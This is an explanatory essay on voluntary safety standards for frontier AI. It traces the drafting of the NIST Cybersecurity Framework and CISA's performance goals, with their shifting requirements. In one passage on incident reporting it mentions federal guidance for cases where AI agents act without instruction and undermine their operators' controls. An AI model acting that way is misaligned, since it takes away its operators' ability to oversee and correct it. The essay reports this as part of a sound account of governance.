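# Voluntary Consensus Standards for Frontier AI Safety and Their Credibility

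## What voluntary consensus standards are, and what credibility requires of them

A voluntary consensus standard is a document of agreed requirements or practices that interested parties write together under rules of fair procedure. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. Governments and AI companies are now trying to write safety standards in similar ways for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), frontier AI differs from other AI because it could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

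The companies that train frontier AI models (developers) hold much of the technical knowledge that a standard would need, and they would also bear the cost of meeting it. This raises the question of when anyone outside the industry should trust a safety standard that the industry helped to write and may decline to follow. Cybersecurity offers an American precedent. In 2013 and 2014, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no power to regulate, convened companies and others to write the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). Another agency later based its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs) on that framework.

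### Standards, frameworks, goals and regulations

People use these words loosely, but the differences between them affect what a reader can expect of each text. Home fire safety has examples of them all.

A standard sets out agreed requirements or practices for repeated use. The international definition, which NIST adopts in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), adds that it is "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". For example, a standard might specify how loud a smoke alarm must be and how a laboratory should measure that. A framework is an organised list of outcomes or practices from which each organisation chooses, usually without a pass mark. A fire service's leaflet on the kitchen, the wiring and the escape route is similar, because each household takes the advice that fits. A performance goal is a specific practice that a government asks people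 to achieve, such as having a working alarm on every floor, worded so that it is clear whether they have done it. A regulation is compulsory, such as a rule that landlords must fit alarms or pay a fine.

Regulations often require compliance with voluntary standards. A housing regulation may say that the alarm must meet the standard, and US federal policy encourages this. Circular A-119 of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own, except where that would conflict with the law or be impractical. Wording that companies negotiated as voluntary can therefore later become a legal duty.

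The circular also covers conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process or organisation fulfils the requirements. The alarm's manufacturer might declare that the alarm complies, a laboratory might test it, or an independent body might certify it. These methods differ a good deal in how much an outsider has to take on trust.

The circular's term "performance standard" is easily confused with the performance goals above. OMB uses it for a standard that states the required result and leaves the method open, whereas a prescriptive standard may specify materials or design. Agencies should prefer performance standards where feasible. For AI, a performance standard would require that a model withhold certain help from an attacker, while a prescriptive standard would require a particular filter.

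### How a consensus process works

OMB recognises a voluntary consensus process by five attributes:

- **Openness.** Interested parties can take part on equal terms, and the procedures are transparent.
- **Balance.** A broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- **Due process.** Participants get adequate notice, time to review drafts, access to one another's objections and an impartial way of settling conflicts.
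- **Appeal.** Somebody impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- **Consensus.** The parties reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

Consensus in this sense means that more than a simple majority agrees and that the committee has considered every objection and tried to resolve it. LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* quotes this working definition from the Laser Institute of America, which runs the committee for the American laser safety standards. A dissenter can be outvoted, but under the rules of the American National Standards Institute, a private body that accredits standards writers, the dissenter must still get a written answer with reasons. The voting members must also see any unresolved objection so that they can change their votes. These rules are in the 2025 edition of the institute's Essential Requirements, ANSI (2025),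 and are unchanged in ANSI (2026).

Under the same rules, balance means that no single interest category should make up more than one-third of the voting members on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on a committee that writes other standards. ISHN's *Participate in the ISEA standard consensus process* lists producers, users, government, and general interest (people who neither make nor use the product) as typical categories in the safety equipment trade.

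Capping producers at one-third of a committee's seats works well when every member votes, but much less well when members from outside industry don't take part. One voting rule that ANSI suggests as an example requires a majority of the committee to cast a vote and two-thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, to approve. Suppose 10 of a committee's 30 members are producers. If everyone votes and only the producers object, the text passes with exactly two-thirds. If one of the other 20 abstains, it fails, with 19 votes out of 29. Now suppose only 16 members vote, with the 10 producers in favour, five others against and one abstaining. The producers' text passes by 10 to 5. Low participation from outside industry is a practical concern, and OMB tells agencies to look at fees and other barriers that keep public interest groups away.

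The cap is also less strict than it looks. ANSI describes it as the historical criterion, lets its standards council approve a different formula, and asks a committee that lacks balance to carry out "outreach". Nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party alleges it in writing. A committee on frontier AI would also have trouble sorting its members by interest, because a large cloud company may train its own models, sell access to other developers' models and use both in its products.

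US law also uses the five attributes to define a standards body, which it shields from the harshest form of antitrust liability while the body develops standards. Contreras (2019) describes a case in which a standards organisation for testing anti-malware software claimed this protection, and the Justice Department argued that the court should first determine whether the organisation qualified. Competitors who meet to agree on safety rules therefore have a legal reason to let other people take part.

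NIST, by contrast, consults widely on its frameworks and then settles the text itself. Its 2024 standards plan, though neither a standard nor a framework, illustrates the method. NIST took in more than 65 comments, held listening sessions, published a draft, received 57 more comments and revised it, and its own editorial board approved the result. No committee of outside interests voted. NIST calls the process behind its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework "consensus-driven", which is a reasonable description of the consultation, but the label does not imply a one-third cap or a right of appeal. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides, separates the voluntary guidelines that agencies write from standards proper. A voluntary framework can also lack openness altogether. The White House finalised one for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it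 to the public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the following month.

### What a frontier AI safety standard would have to cover

Much of the material for a standard already exists in the safety policies that developers publish for testing and safeguarding their own models. The research organisation METR catalogues twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and most follow the same logic. The developer identifies the severe risks it will guard against, such as help with biological weapons, and tests each model for capabilities that would make the harm possible. When a model approaches a threshold set in advance, the developer strengthens safeguards against misuse and tightens security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy. The policies also set conditions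 for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are not ready (METR, 2025).

A standard depends on thresholds that specify when a developer must act, and on reliable tests that show whether a model has crossed them. Before setting thresholds, someone has to choose which risks to cover, and developers have so far made that choice themselves. Risks left out at this stage never get tested. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, explains how the Forum's members decide which risks belong in their policies.

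A standard would also need two parts that involve people outside the company, incident reporting and outside review. Recent federal guidance covers some incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for cases in which AI agents act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. Outside review is less developed. In its 2024 plan, NIST ranked testing methods and incident response among the topics ready for standardisation, though it said some sub-topics needed more study. It put conformity assessment among the topics that needed more scientific work first. Experts may therefore agree on what a developer should do some time before they agree on how to check it.

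### Four questions about credibility

A fair process can still produce an empty text. Every party may have had its say, every objection its written answer, and the document may ask for nothing that companies were not doing already. OMB seems alert to this, since it also tells agencies to weigh the protection a standard gives, the clarity of its wording, their ability to enforce it, and changes in technology since the last revision. For frontier AI the matter comes down to four questions:

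1. Could a developer fail the text?
2. Can an outsider find out?
3. Does failure cost anything?
4. Is the text revised as fast as the models change?

Whether a developer could fail depends mostly on wording. Here is an invented requirement on biological risk, first in a vague sentence and then in a precise one:

> The developer shall carry out appropriate testing for dangerous biological capabilities before releasing a model.
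>
> Before releasing a model, the developer shall test it on the 200 questions in Annex B. If the model answers more than 60 correctly, the developer shall not release it until an outside laboratory has confirmed that the model's safeguards block those answers.

A developer could satisfy the vague sentence with an afternoon's work by one engineer, if it considered that appropriate, and could then release the model whatever the tests showed. Under the precise sentence, a developer that releases a model with a score of 61 and no laboratory report has failed to comply, and anyone with the score sheet can say so.

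Real texts often resemble the first version. One industry threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) depends on whether a model "meaningfully reduces" the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs, and the passage gives no figure. The Forum means the threshold mainly as a prompt for further assessment or safeguards, and there is a respectable argument for leaving numbers out. NIST warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent, and perhaps nobody can yet justify the 60 in the invented example. A precise standard can also be lax. If the limit were 190, the sentence would be just as clear but almost impossible to fail. Developers could also train their models on a published list of questions, so a working version would have to keep the list secret.

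Compliance is harder to check for AI than for smoke alarms, because an outsider can buy an alarm and burn some paper under it, while the decisive tests of a frontier model often take place inside the company before release. Much of a standard's credibility therefore depends on who does the checking and who sees the result. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord under which each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, allows more public scrutiny. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's design as leaving companies to devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies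 the power to verify their claims.

Failing to meet a standard can have serious consequences even when the standard is voluntary. A customer may write the standard into a contract, a certifier may withdraw its mark, and a court may treat the standard as a measure of reasonable care. A legislature can also create a safe harbour, a rule that protects an organisation from some liability only if it followed a named standard. Without any of these consequences, the organisation risks only its reputation, and only if somebody finds out. This is the case for the September accord for now. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary, though its signatories wrote that it may in time make sense to turn the steps into law.

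Formal standards look weakest in how slowly they are revised. ANSI ordinarily requires a committee to act to revise or reaffirm a standard within five years, with possible extensions, and approval lapses after ten. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that international standards also typically come up for revision every five years, although a committee may start sooner. ANSI also offers the option of continuous maintenance. A single developer can rewrite its own policy far faster, but a company that is about to miss a threshold can then move it. A slow, balanced committee is hard to rush into a concession, and it is not obvious how to speed up revision without losing some of that protection.

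Evidence on these questions is uneven. ANSI and the standards organisation ULSE split a standard's effect on safety into conformance, meaning whether people do what it says, and effectiveness, meaning whether doing so would reduce the risk. Few methods measure both. Drafting records show who asked for which words and whether they got them, but seldom why the drafters agreed. Comparing successive drafts can establish that a requirement grew weaker, but showing that developers caused the change takes more than that comparison and a count of committee seats. Surveys measure reported use. Outcome studies come closer to measuring effectiveness by looking at breaches or losses, but organisations that adopt a standard may have been more careful to begin with. An economic model can explain why a developer would favour a lax rule, or sometimes a strict one that burdens its rivals, but its conclusions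 depend on its assumptions. Audits of companies' promises test conformance directly, within the limits of what the auditor can observe. The only evidence on what happens over decades when an industry writes its own rules and a government agency watches comes from case studies of other fields, such as finance. These studies are few, and the fields differ from AI in ways that could matter.

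## The drafting record of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST got the job of writing the Cybersecurity Framework only after Congress had tried and failed to pass a cybersecurity law. It wrote the first version in one year, mostly in public, and published the answers to its questions, several drafts and its summaries of what people said at the workshops. In several places, a reader can trace a phrase in the final text to the meeting where someone asked for it.

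### Why the task went to NIST

In 2012 the US Senate considered the Cybersecurity Act, a bill to improve security at companies that run critical infrastructure such as water, electricity and transport. According to Congressional Digest, negotiators removed provisions that would have let the Department of Homeland Security regulate these companies, and instead offered businesses incentives to meet certain security standards. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, still opposed the bill because it thought the government would be too involved in creating the standards. The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time* reports that the final attempt failed in November 2012, when a motion to advance the bill received 51 votes to 47 but needed 60.

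President Obama then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. It directed NIST to lead the development of a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. As the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) explains, the order, unlike a law, could not exempt companies from liability for sharing information about threats, and it gave no agency new power to regulate.

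The Congressional Research Service notes that none of the major bills in the previous two Congresses had given NIST this role. NIST's *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1* attributes the choice to the agency's lack of regulatory power, its reputation for unbiased science and its long experience of working with industry. After the fight over Homeland Security's powers, an agency with no such powers was probably the easiest for companies to accept.

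NIST drew seven design criteria from the order. The framework had to:

1. identify security standards and guidelines that apply across sectors;
2. offer a prioritised, flexible, repeatable, performance-based and cost-effective approach;
3. help owners and operators identify, assess and manage their risks;
4. leave room for technical innovation and for differences between organisations;
5. stay neutral between technologies, so that suppliers could compete;
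6. include guidance for measuring how well an organisation implements it;
7. identify areas for later improvement.

The demands for flexibility and measurement are hard to reconcile, because if each organisation chooses its own practices, they have little in common to measure. *Executive Order 13636* (2013), published in the Federal Register, made the Secretary of Homeland Security, not NIST, responsible for supplying performance goals. It gave NIST 240 days to publish a preliminary version of the framework and one year to finish it.

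### From questions to text

NIST began by publishing a request for information, a list of questions about how organisations managed cyber risk and which standards they already used. It then repeated a cycle that its adviser Adam Sedgewick described in Nextgov's *NIST cyber framework depends on you*. NIST released a document, discussed the responses at a workshop, posted what it had heard and used that to write the next draft.

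| Date | Step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February to 8 April 2013 | Request for information | Over 270 responses, which set the agenda for Pittsburgh |
| 3 April | Workshop 1, Washington | Explained the order and the process |
| 29–31 May | Workshop 2, Pittsburgh | NIST posted a draft outline on 28 June |
| 10–12 July | Workshop 3, San Diego | NIST published a full discussion draft on 28 August |
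| 11–13 September | Workshop 4, Dallas | NIST published the Preliminary Framework on 29 October |
| 29 October to 13 December | 45-day comment period | 202 submissions, with nearly 2,500 separate comments |
| 14–15 November | Workshop 5, Raleigh | Discussion of the preliminary text and of what "adoption" means |
| 12 February 2014 | Publication of version 1.0 | |

NIST's *Initial Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses* (2013) shows how the first of these steps worked. It covers 243 responses. NIST had set aside spam and marketing material, which may explain why the total is lower than the 270. Staff marked the relevant passages, grouped them into themes and counted how many responses discussed each one. Risk management came up in 197 responses (81%), senior managers' engagement in 163 (67%) and flexibility in 87 (36%). Only 51 (21%) discussed baseline security, meaning core practices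 that any organisation should follow. NIST then added questions on each theme for participants in Pittsburgh, such as what flexibility should mean and how to define a baseline that would work across sectors.

These counts measure how many people raised a subject, not what they wanted done about it. For example, one response that NIST quoted under flexibility warned that an overly flexible framework might not adequately protect all critical infrastructure.

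Some of the influence is easy to trace. One respondent wrote that the framework should set desired outcomes and point to global standards rather than list mandatory controls. Participants in Dallas asked NIST to express the central part of the text as outcomes, and the final version does so. Participants in San Diego supported the five headings in the outline but wanted some reworded, so "Know" and "Prevent" became "Identify" and "Protect". They also thought the headings looked like steps to take in order, and Version 1.0 states that organisations can work on all five at once.

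Other changes made the text less demanding. In its first *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (June 2013), NIST promised a way for an organisation to express the "maturity" of its risk management. The outline included "implementation levels", which could show how far an organisation had implemented the framework. According to NIST's July 2013 *Update*, people in San Diego worried that the levels would not reflect how many organisations, especially small businesses, are structured. By February 2014 NIST had renamed the levels "tiers" and written that they "do not represent maturity levels". NIST's summaries don't establish that the worry caused the change.

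The idea of a common minimum also faded. The order had called for a "Baseline Framework". NIST's director gave a speech at the first workshop, published as *Cybersecurity Framework Workshop*, in which he named "cyber hygiene" as one of three main topics, meaning core practices for every organisation, whatever its mission. NIST was still looking for such practices in June, but Version 1.0 has no required set of them.

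Several participants in Raleigh asked what an organisation would have to do to count as having adopted the framework. NIST's December 2013 *Update* reports general consensus that an organisation has adopted the framework if it uses it as a key part of its systematic process for identifying, assessing, prioritising "and/or communicating" its risks and its plans for them. On this definition, a company could adopt the framework without adding any safeguards. The consensus did not last. NIST's *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) reports that commenters had since proposed other definitions, and that a significant number wanted the document to repeat throughout that it was voluntary. NIST also replaced the document's privacy appendix with a method that stakeholders had proposed.

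### What the framework contains

NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014) has three parts: the core, the profiles and the tiers.

The core is a long table of outcomes grouped under five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The functions are divided into 22 categories, such as asset management and access control. Each category contains subcategories, which are short statements of a result. Informative references beside each subcategory point to sections of existing standards that describe a way to achieve it.

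The first subcategory, ID.AM-1, reads: "Physical devices and systems within the organization are inventoried." Its references lead to six documents:

- the Critical Security Controls, a list of priority defences, control 1;
- COBIT 5, a guide to managing information technology, two practices;
- ISA 62443-2-1, on security programmes for industrial control systems, one clause;
- ISA 62443-3-3, on the technical security of those systems, one requirement;
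- ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, two controls;
- NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of controls for federal systems, control CM-8.

The subcategory gives no deadline, no required level of detail and no share of devices that the list must cover. A reader who wants more detail has to consult the references. CM-8, for example, calls for a documented inventory that accurately reflects the current system, but lets the organisation decide how often to review it. The final text describes the references as "illustrative and not exhaustive", after commenters on the preliminary draft asked NIST to make clear that organisations could use other standards.

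A profile is an organisation's selection of outcomes from the core. The Current Profile lists the outcomes the organisation achieves now, and the Target Profile lists those it wants to achieve. The organisation compares the two, ranks the gaps by cost, benefit and business need, and plans how to close them. The tiers describe how an organisation manages risk in general. They range from Partial (tier 1), where it reacts to problems as they come, through Risk Informed and Repeatable, to Adaptive (tier 4), where it keeps adjusting its practices to new threats.

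Suppose a water company has an accurate list of the computers in its head office but has never listed the controllers at its 40 remote pumping stations. Its Current Profile should show the gap. The company may then decide that visiting every station would cost too much and leave the controllers out of its Target Profile. Under the framework, successful implementation means achieving the outcomes in the organisation's own Target Profile, so the company can succeed even if an attacker breaches an unlisted controller. The framework also allows an organisation that finds it is "overinvesting" in some outcomes to shift the money elsewhere.

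### Why there is no pass mark

NIST's main reason was that organisations differ. A bank and a water company have different equipment, attackers and tolerance for risk, so one list of compulsory controls might suit neither. Its director gave a practical reason at the first workshop. He said NIST would "lead by following", because companies would have to build the practices into their daily business, and that the framework would be useful only if it was their own work.

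Respondents to the request for information also argued against fixed controls. One wrote that money spent on proving compliance is not available for managing risk. Another argued that attackers change their methods quickly and could easily avoid mandatory controls that stayed the same. A third pointed out that control systems in sectors such as water last 15 to 30 years, so a rigid standard could force companies to replace expensive equipment that still works reliably.

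These are serious arguments, though they also suited companies that preferred to avoid obligations. They are stronger for some practices than for others. A rule that names a particular defence may well be out of date in three years, but companies still need to know which devices are on their networks even when attackers change their tools. NIST could have fixed a short list of such basics and left the rest open.

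Critics at the time thought the voluntary approach was too weak. The Congressional Research Service reports the argument that the executive order offered little more than existing processes. Supporters of regulation said that voluntary efforts had not provided enough protection, while regulation had worked in electricity and finance. Their opponents replied that more federal requirements would be costly and ineffective and might slow innovation. A commentary on Mondaq criticized the framework for a different reason, calling the October 2013 draft "a net loss for security" because the commentator expected the privacy provisions to make it expensive for companies to share information about attacks.

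The drafting process also limited how much the framework could demand of companies with the best security. According to slides from NIST's *3rd Cybersecurity Framework Workshop* (2013), participants in San Diego wanted the framework to "support the business" and to include good practices already in use without disrupting them. Version 1.0 accordingly describes itself as an assembly of practices "that are working effectively in industry today". A company with weak security could still learn a good deal from it, but one that already followed the cited standards would find little new to do.

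NIST did only part of what the order required on measurement. Its analysis of the first responses listed metrics as a gap, meaning the answers were not sufficient to meet the order's goal, and in June it was still asking for metrics based on outcomes. Good measures may not have existed, or the companies that had them may have seen no advantage in offering them; the published summaries fit either explanation. Version 1.0 lets an organisation measure its progress from its Current Profile to its Target Profile, but it has no scale for how fully an outcome must be in place and no standard profile template, so two companies' results may not be comparable.

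NIST's *Update on the Cybersecurity Framework* (2014) summarises first-year feedback from a second request for information and a workshop in Tampa that October. Many users found the framework helpful for explaining cyber risk to executives, suppliers and business partners. A small rural telephone and internet provider said its technical staff had feared another burden until they realised they could pick one, two or three items to improve and follow the references, a reaction that a long compulsory checklist would be unlikely to get.

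The same feedback shows the drawbacks. The tiers appeared to be the least-used part of the framework. Some organisations measured themselves against the framework, but others thought it was harmful to use it to compare organisations. A respondent from finance said that, without sample profiles, it was hard to understand what regulators and other outsiders expected. Another, from the information technology sector, wanted NIST to publish a profile for each tier, each more demanding than the last. NIST's speakers in Tampa said the agency did not intend to set up a conformity assessment programme, so checking was left to companies and whatever private schemes they chose.

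Respondents worried that Congress or regulators would make the framework compulsory, and many companies seem to have valued the absence of a pass mark for this reason. One respondent wanted regulators to state that they would not use the framework as evidence in examinations, and that firms that implemented it in good faith would not be punished for weaknesses they found. The framework may still matter in court. The Congressional Research Service observed that people suing after a cyber incident might cite recommendations published under the order as evidence of reasonable care.

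### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

NIST did not originally plan to keep the framework, and in its progress reports in the winter of 2013 and 2014 it discussed eventually handing it to industry or to another organisation outside government. In 2014 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which wrote NIST's role into law and described the work as "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led". When NIST opened the first revision in December 2015, it still asked in its Federal Register notice whether another body should take over some or all of the coordination. NIST ran both that revision and the next one itself.

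Version 1.1 of the framework took 28 months. NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018) lists 105 responses to the request for information, over 120 to a first draft in January 2017 and over 85 to a second draft that December. More than 1,200 people took part in the 2016 and 2017 workshops, according to the letter NIST (2018) published with the new version in April 2018. Version 1.1 covers identity management and security risks from suppliers in more detail, and adds a subcategory on vulnerability disclosure, which concerns how an organisation handles reports of flaws in its systems.

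NIST returned to measurement during this revision. The law firm Venable (2017) described a new section in the January 2017 draft, "Measuring and Demonstrating Cybersecurity", as the agency's first steps towards guidance on metrics. In the final version, this became a section on self-assessment, which organisations could use to examine their own risks without having to demonstrate anything to others.

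Version 2.0 took about two years, from a request for information in February 2022 to publication in February 2024. MeriTalk reported 134 comments by early June 2022. According to Industrial Cyber's *NIST provides initial summary analysis of RFI responses*, NIST sorted them into 25 subthemes under seven themes, six of which concerned the framework. In its *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Cybersecurity RFI* (2022), NIST promised public webinars, workshops and at least one draft for comment, much as in 2013. The main structural change was a sixth function, Govern, which covers how an organisation's leaders set and oversee its approach to cyber risk.

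Each revision took longer than the original, which was drafted in a year, partly because of the framework's users. At the end of 2014, participants widely agreed that it was too early for an update and that they needed more time with the first version. Organisations that have built plans and contracts around a text have good reason not to want it to change, and a framework that mostly specifies outcomes can go unrevised for longer than one that specifies particular defences.

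### How far the record can be trusted as evidence

The record is good evidence that the process was open and quick. NIST posted the responses and comments, webcast the workshops and met the one-year deadline, although the preliminary version came 19 days late. Anyone can also check which standards the framework drew on, because its core cites them line by line.

The participation figures are harder to interpret. NIST's own history reports over 3,000 workshop attendees and 15,000 comments but does not explain how it counted them. The formal period drew far fewer comments, nearly 2,500. The programme manager told NIST's news service that the 105 responses on version 1.1 represented thousands of organisations, because many industry associations had written on behalf of all their members. That suggests wide reach, but also that a fairly small number of associations supplied much of the input.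 NIST had no equivalent of the one-third cap to offset this.

The drafting record does not establish whether the framework made anyone more secure. In December 2014 the Congressional Research Service judged that it would take more experience to assess the framework's success. A year later NIST asked users how far the framework had reduced their risk, and asked them to "cite the metrics you use to track such reductions, if any."

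## How the framework became government performance goals

The CSF helps an organisation arrange its choices but does not rank practices by priority. A small water company with one technician and money for three improvements could read the whole framework and still not know which three to make. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, often heard this complaint. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2022), the first edition of the CPGs, called the framework invaluable but reported that small organisations had trouble working out which investments would have the greatest effect. Many organisations still lacked basic protections such as backups and multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

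The CPGs are a short list of practices that CISA wants every operator of critical infrastructure to adopt first. CISA took comments from many organisations but decided the final text itself, so the CPGs are not a voluntary consensus standard. They attach specific practices, some with numbers, to a framework that companies could hardly fail to meet.

### From the 2021 memorandum to CPG 2.0

The White House asked Homeland Security for performance goals in the 2013 executive order, and President Biden cited the same clause in a memorandum of 28 July 2021. He signed it shortly after ransomware attacks on the fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline and the meat packer JBS Foods, according to the National Law Review.

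The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Improving Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure Control Systems* (2021) asked for practices "that the American people can trust and should expect". It gave Homeland Security until 22 September 2021 to issue preliminary goals for control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. It also required final goals for all sectors, and further goals for individual sectors, within a year.

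CISA issued the preliminary goals on the day of the September deadline. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *CISA Issues Preliminary Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Goals and Objectives for Critical Infrastructure*, the agency started by comparing existing guidance on control systems. NIST, which helped, described the result as nine categories of "high-level" practices, each with baseline and enhanced objectives (NIST, 2021). High-level practices leave a small organisation with much the same problem as the framework's outcomes.

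CISA tried to be more exact in a later draft, the *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs) Common Baseline*. It wanted measurements that an organisation could easily attest to, preferably with a yes or no, and gave "Implement Zero Trust" as a poor example. Zero trust is an approach to security in which a network trusts no user or device by default. CISA thought it valuable but too poorly defined to measure.

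In the 2022 edition, CISA required each goal to reduce the risk from common attacks, be clear and easy to define, and be affordable even for small and medium-sized organisations. The last requirement keeps the list realistic for a rural water company, but it excludes expensive practices that a large bank could afford. A similar list for frontier AI could include more expensive practices, since frontier companies are few and rich.

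The first CPGs appeared on 27 October 2022, three months late, and were grouped into eight categories, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA releases new infrastructure cybersecurity goals for critical infrastructure* (2022). Cybersecurity Dive counted 37 goals and reported that more than 40% were low-cost and high-impact. The eight categories did not match the framework's five functions, and organisations from several sectors asked for a clearer connection. In March 2023 CISA reordered and renumbered the goals under those functions. This version, CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2023), also has a new goal on recovery planning, based on users' comments on GitHub.

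CISA published version 2.0 of the goals in December 2025 to match CSF 2.0, which has a sixth function, Govern. Under the five Govern goals, an organisation should put its cybersecurity responsibilities in writing, review its policies at least once a year, practise its incident response plan, and manage the risks from suppliers and from outside firms that run its systems. CISA counts four new goals in *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), although its conversion table marks six. It also merged many older goals, so the total fell from 38 to 34. CISA said it removed some goals because they overlapped with others or because few organisations had adopted them.

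### One goal in detail

Every goal has the same parts. In version 2.0, the goal on password strength looks like this:

| Part | Goal 3.B, minimum password strength |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Attackers find the organisation's passwords harder to guess or crack |
| Risk addressed | Brute force, in which an attacker tries one password after another, either at the login page or offline on stolen data |
| Scope | User account passwords |
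| Recommended action | The system enforces a minimum of 16 characters wherever technically feasible |
| CSF reference | PR.AA-01 |
| Cost | Low, meaning under 5% of the annual security budget |
| Impact | High, meaning that it prevents harm severe enough to stop the organisation carrying out its mission |
| Ease of implementation | Simple, meaning a few months' work and little technical expertise |

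The goal focuses on length because each extra character multiplies the number of possible passwords. There are about 8 billion times as many strings of 15 lower-case letters as there are strings of eight, so an attacker who could try every eight-letter string in one minute would need about 15,000 years to try every 15-letter string. People rarely choose random letters, so the real advantage is smaller, but it is still large. CISA also considers length more important than complexity or frequent password changes, and long passphrases are easier to remember.

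The ratings help an organisation decide what to do first. The National Association of Towns and Townships (NATaT, 2023) published a table of the first edition's ratings, in which minimum password strength has low cost, low complexity and high impact. Multifactor authentication has the same impact but costs more and is harder to introduce. A town with very little money might therefore set the password rule this month and budget for the other measures.

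The ratings are CISA's judgements, however. Version 2.0 defines low, moderate and high, but gives no data to support the high rating for passwords. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, points out that the ratings apply mainly to office information technology and may not hold for control systems. The password goal also helps only if the attacker has to guess the password. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive told a Senate committee in June 2021 that the attackers had come in through an old remote-access account with a complicated password and no second factor, so a rule on length would probably not have kept them out.

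### From an outcome to a number

In 2022 the password goal referred to PR.AC-1, a subcategory in version 1.1 of the framework. PR.AC-1 describes an outcome in which an organisation issues, manages, verifies, revokes and audits identities and credentials for authorised devices, users and processes.

A hospital might create accounts through its personnel office, close them when people leave and check the list every year, but let staff choose eight-character passwords, which CISA warned modern tools can crack quickly. It could still fairly claim to have achieved PR.AC-1. An outsider who disagreed would have to argue about what "manages" means, and the answer probably wouldn't be obvious unless the hospital neglected its accounts altogether.

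Under the 2022 goal, organisations should have a system-enforced policy that passwords contain at least 15 characters. The hospital falls short, and an auditor could confirm this in a minute by trying to set a 14-character password. There is an exception for equipment that cannot accept long passwords, such as an old controller on a wind turbine. An organisation that relies on the exception should apply and record other protections, log every login attempt on the device, and prioritise replacing it. An auditor could ask to see those records too.

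The number is flexible, though, because it appears under "recommended action", which CISA defines as example approaches. CISA adds in its FAQ page, *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, that organisations can tailor these actions to their own maturity, technology and risks. The hospital could reply that 12 characters suit its circumstances. It would still miss the recommended number, but nobody has the authority to decide whether it has missed the goal.

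A yes-or-no question does not guarantee a demanding requirement either. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the password goal into a checklist question for water and wastewater systems. The question in EPA's *Protect* (2024) is whether the system requires a minimum password length, and neither the question nor the one-line recommendation under it gives a figure. A utility with a six-character minimum could truthfully answer yes.

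CISA's own numbers have also come and gone. The table compares the draft baseline with the versions of March 2023 and December 2025.

| Practice | Draft | March 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum password length | 12 characters | 15 | 16 |
| First security training for new staff | Within 30 days | Within 10 days | Before they use computer systems |
| Updating the list of devices | At least monthly | At least monthly | "Regularly", and more often for critical ones |
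| Response to failed logins | Lock the account after five or fewer | Alert staff after a set number, such as five in two minutes, and block further attempts | Alert staff after "a specific number" |
| Outside security tests | At least once a year | "Regularly" | "Regularly" |
| Fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit | Within "<X> timeframe" | Within a "risk-informed span of time" | "In a timely manner" |

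The rules on passwords and training became stricter, while the other four became vaguer. CISA's draft left a blank for the number of days an organisation should have to fix known flaws, and the agency never filled it in. CISA still uses having no known flaws in internet-facing systems as its model of a good goal, but the actual goal is now to have a programme that deals with flaws in good time.

The 2023 version recommended at least one "pizza party" or similar event a year so that office technology staff and control-system staff would get to know each other. Version 2.0 replaced this checkable goal with advice to maintain "continuous collaboration" between the two teams, and it is hard to say when a company has failed to do that.

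There may be good reasons for the looser wording. A hospital cannot always take a scanner out of use to install an update, and a deadline that suits an office may be dangerous in a chemical plant. CISA does not explain in its summary of the changes in version 2.0 why it dropped the monthly deadline for the device list, so it is unclear whether operators asked for the change.

### What the link to the framework means in law

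CISA links each CPG to the CSF subcategories it most closely relates to, so an organisation that uses the framework can see where the goal belongs. Meeting a goal does not necessarily fulfil the whole subcategory. In version 2.0 of the CPGs, as in earlier versions, CISA also claims that an organisation that has implemented the framework will need no additional work to implement the relevant goals, but the example of the imaginary hospital suggests otherwise.

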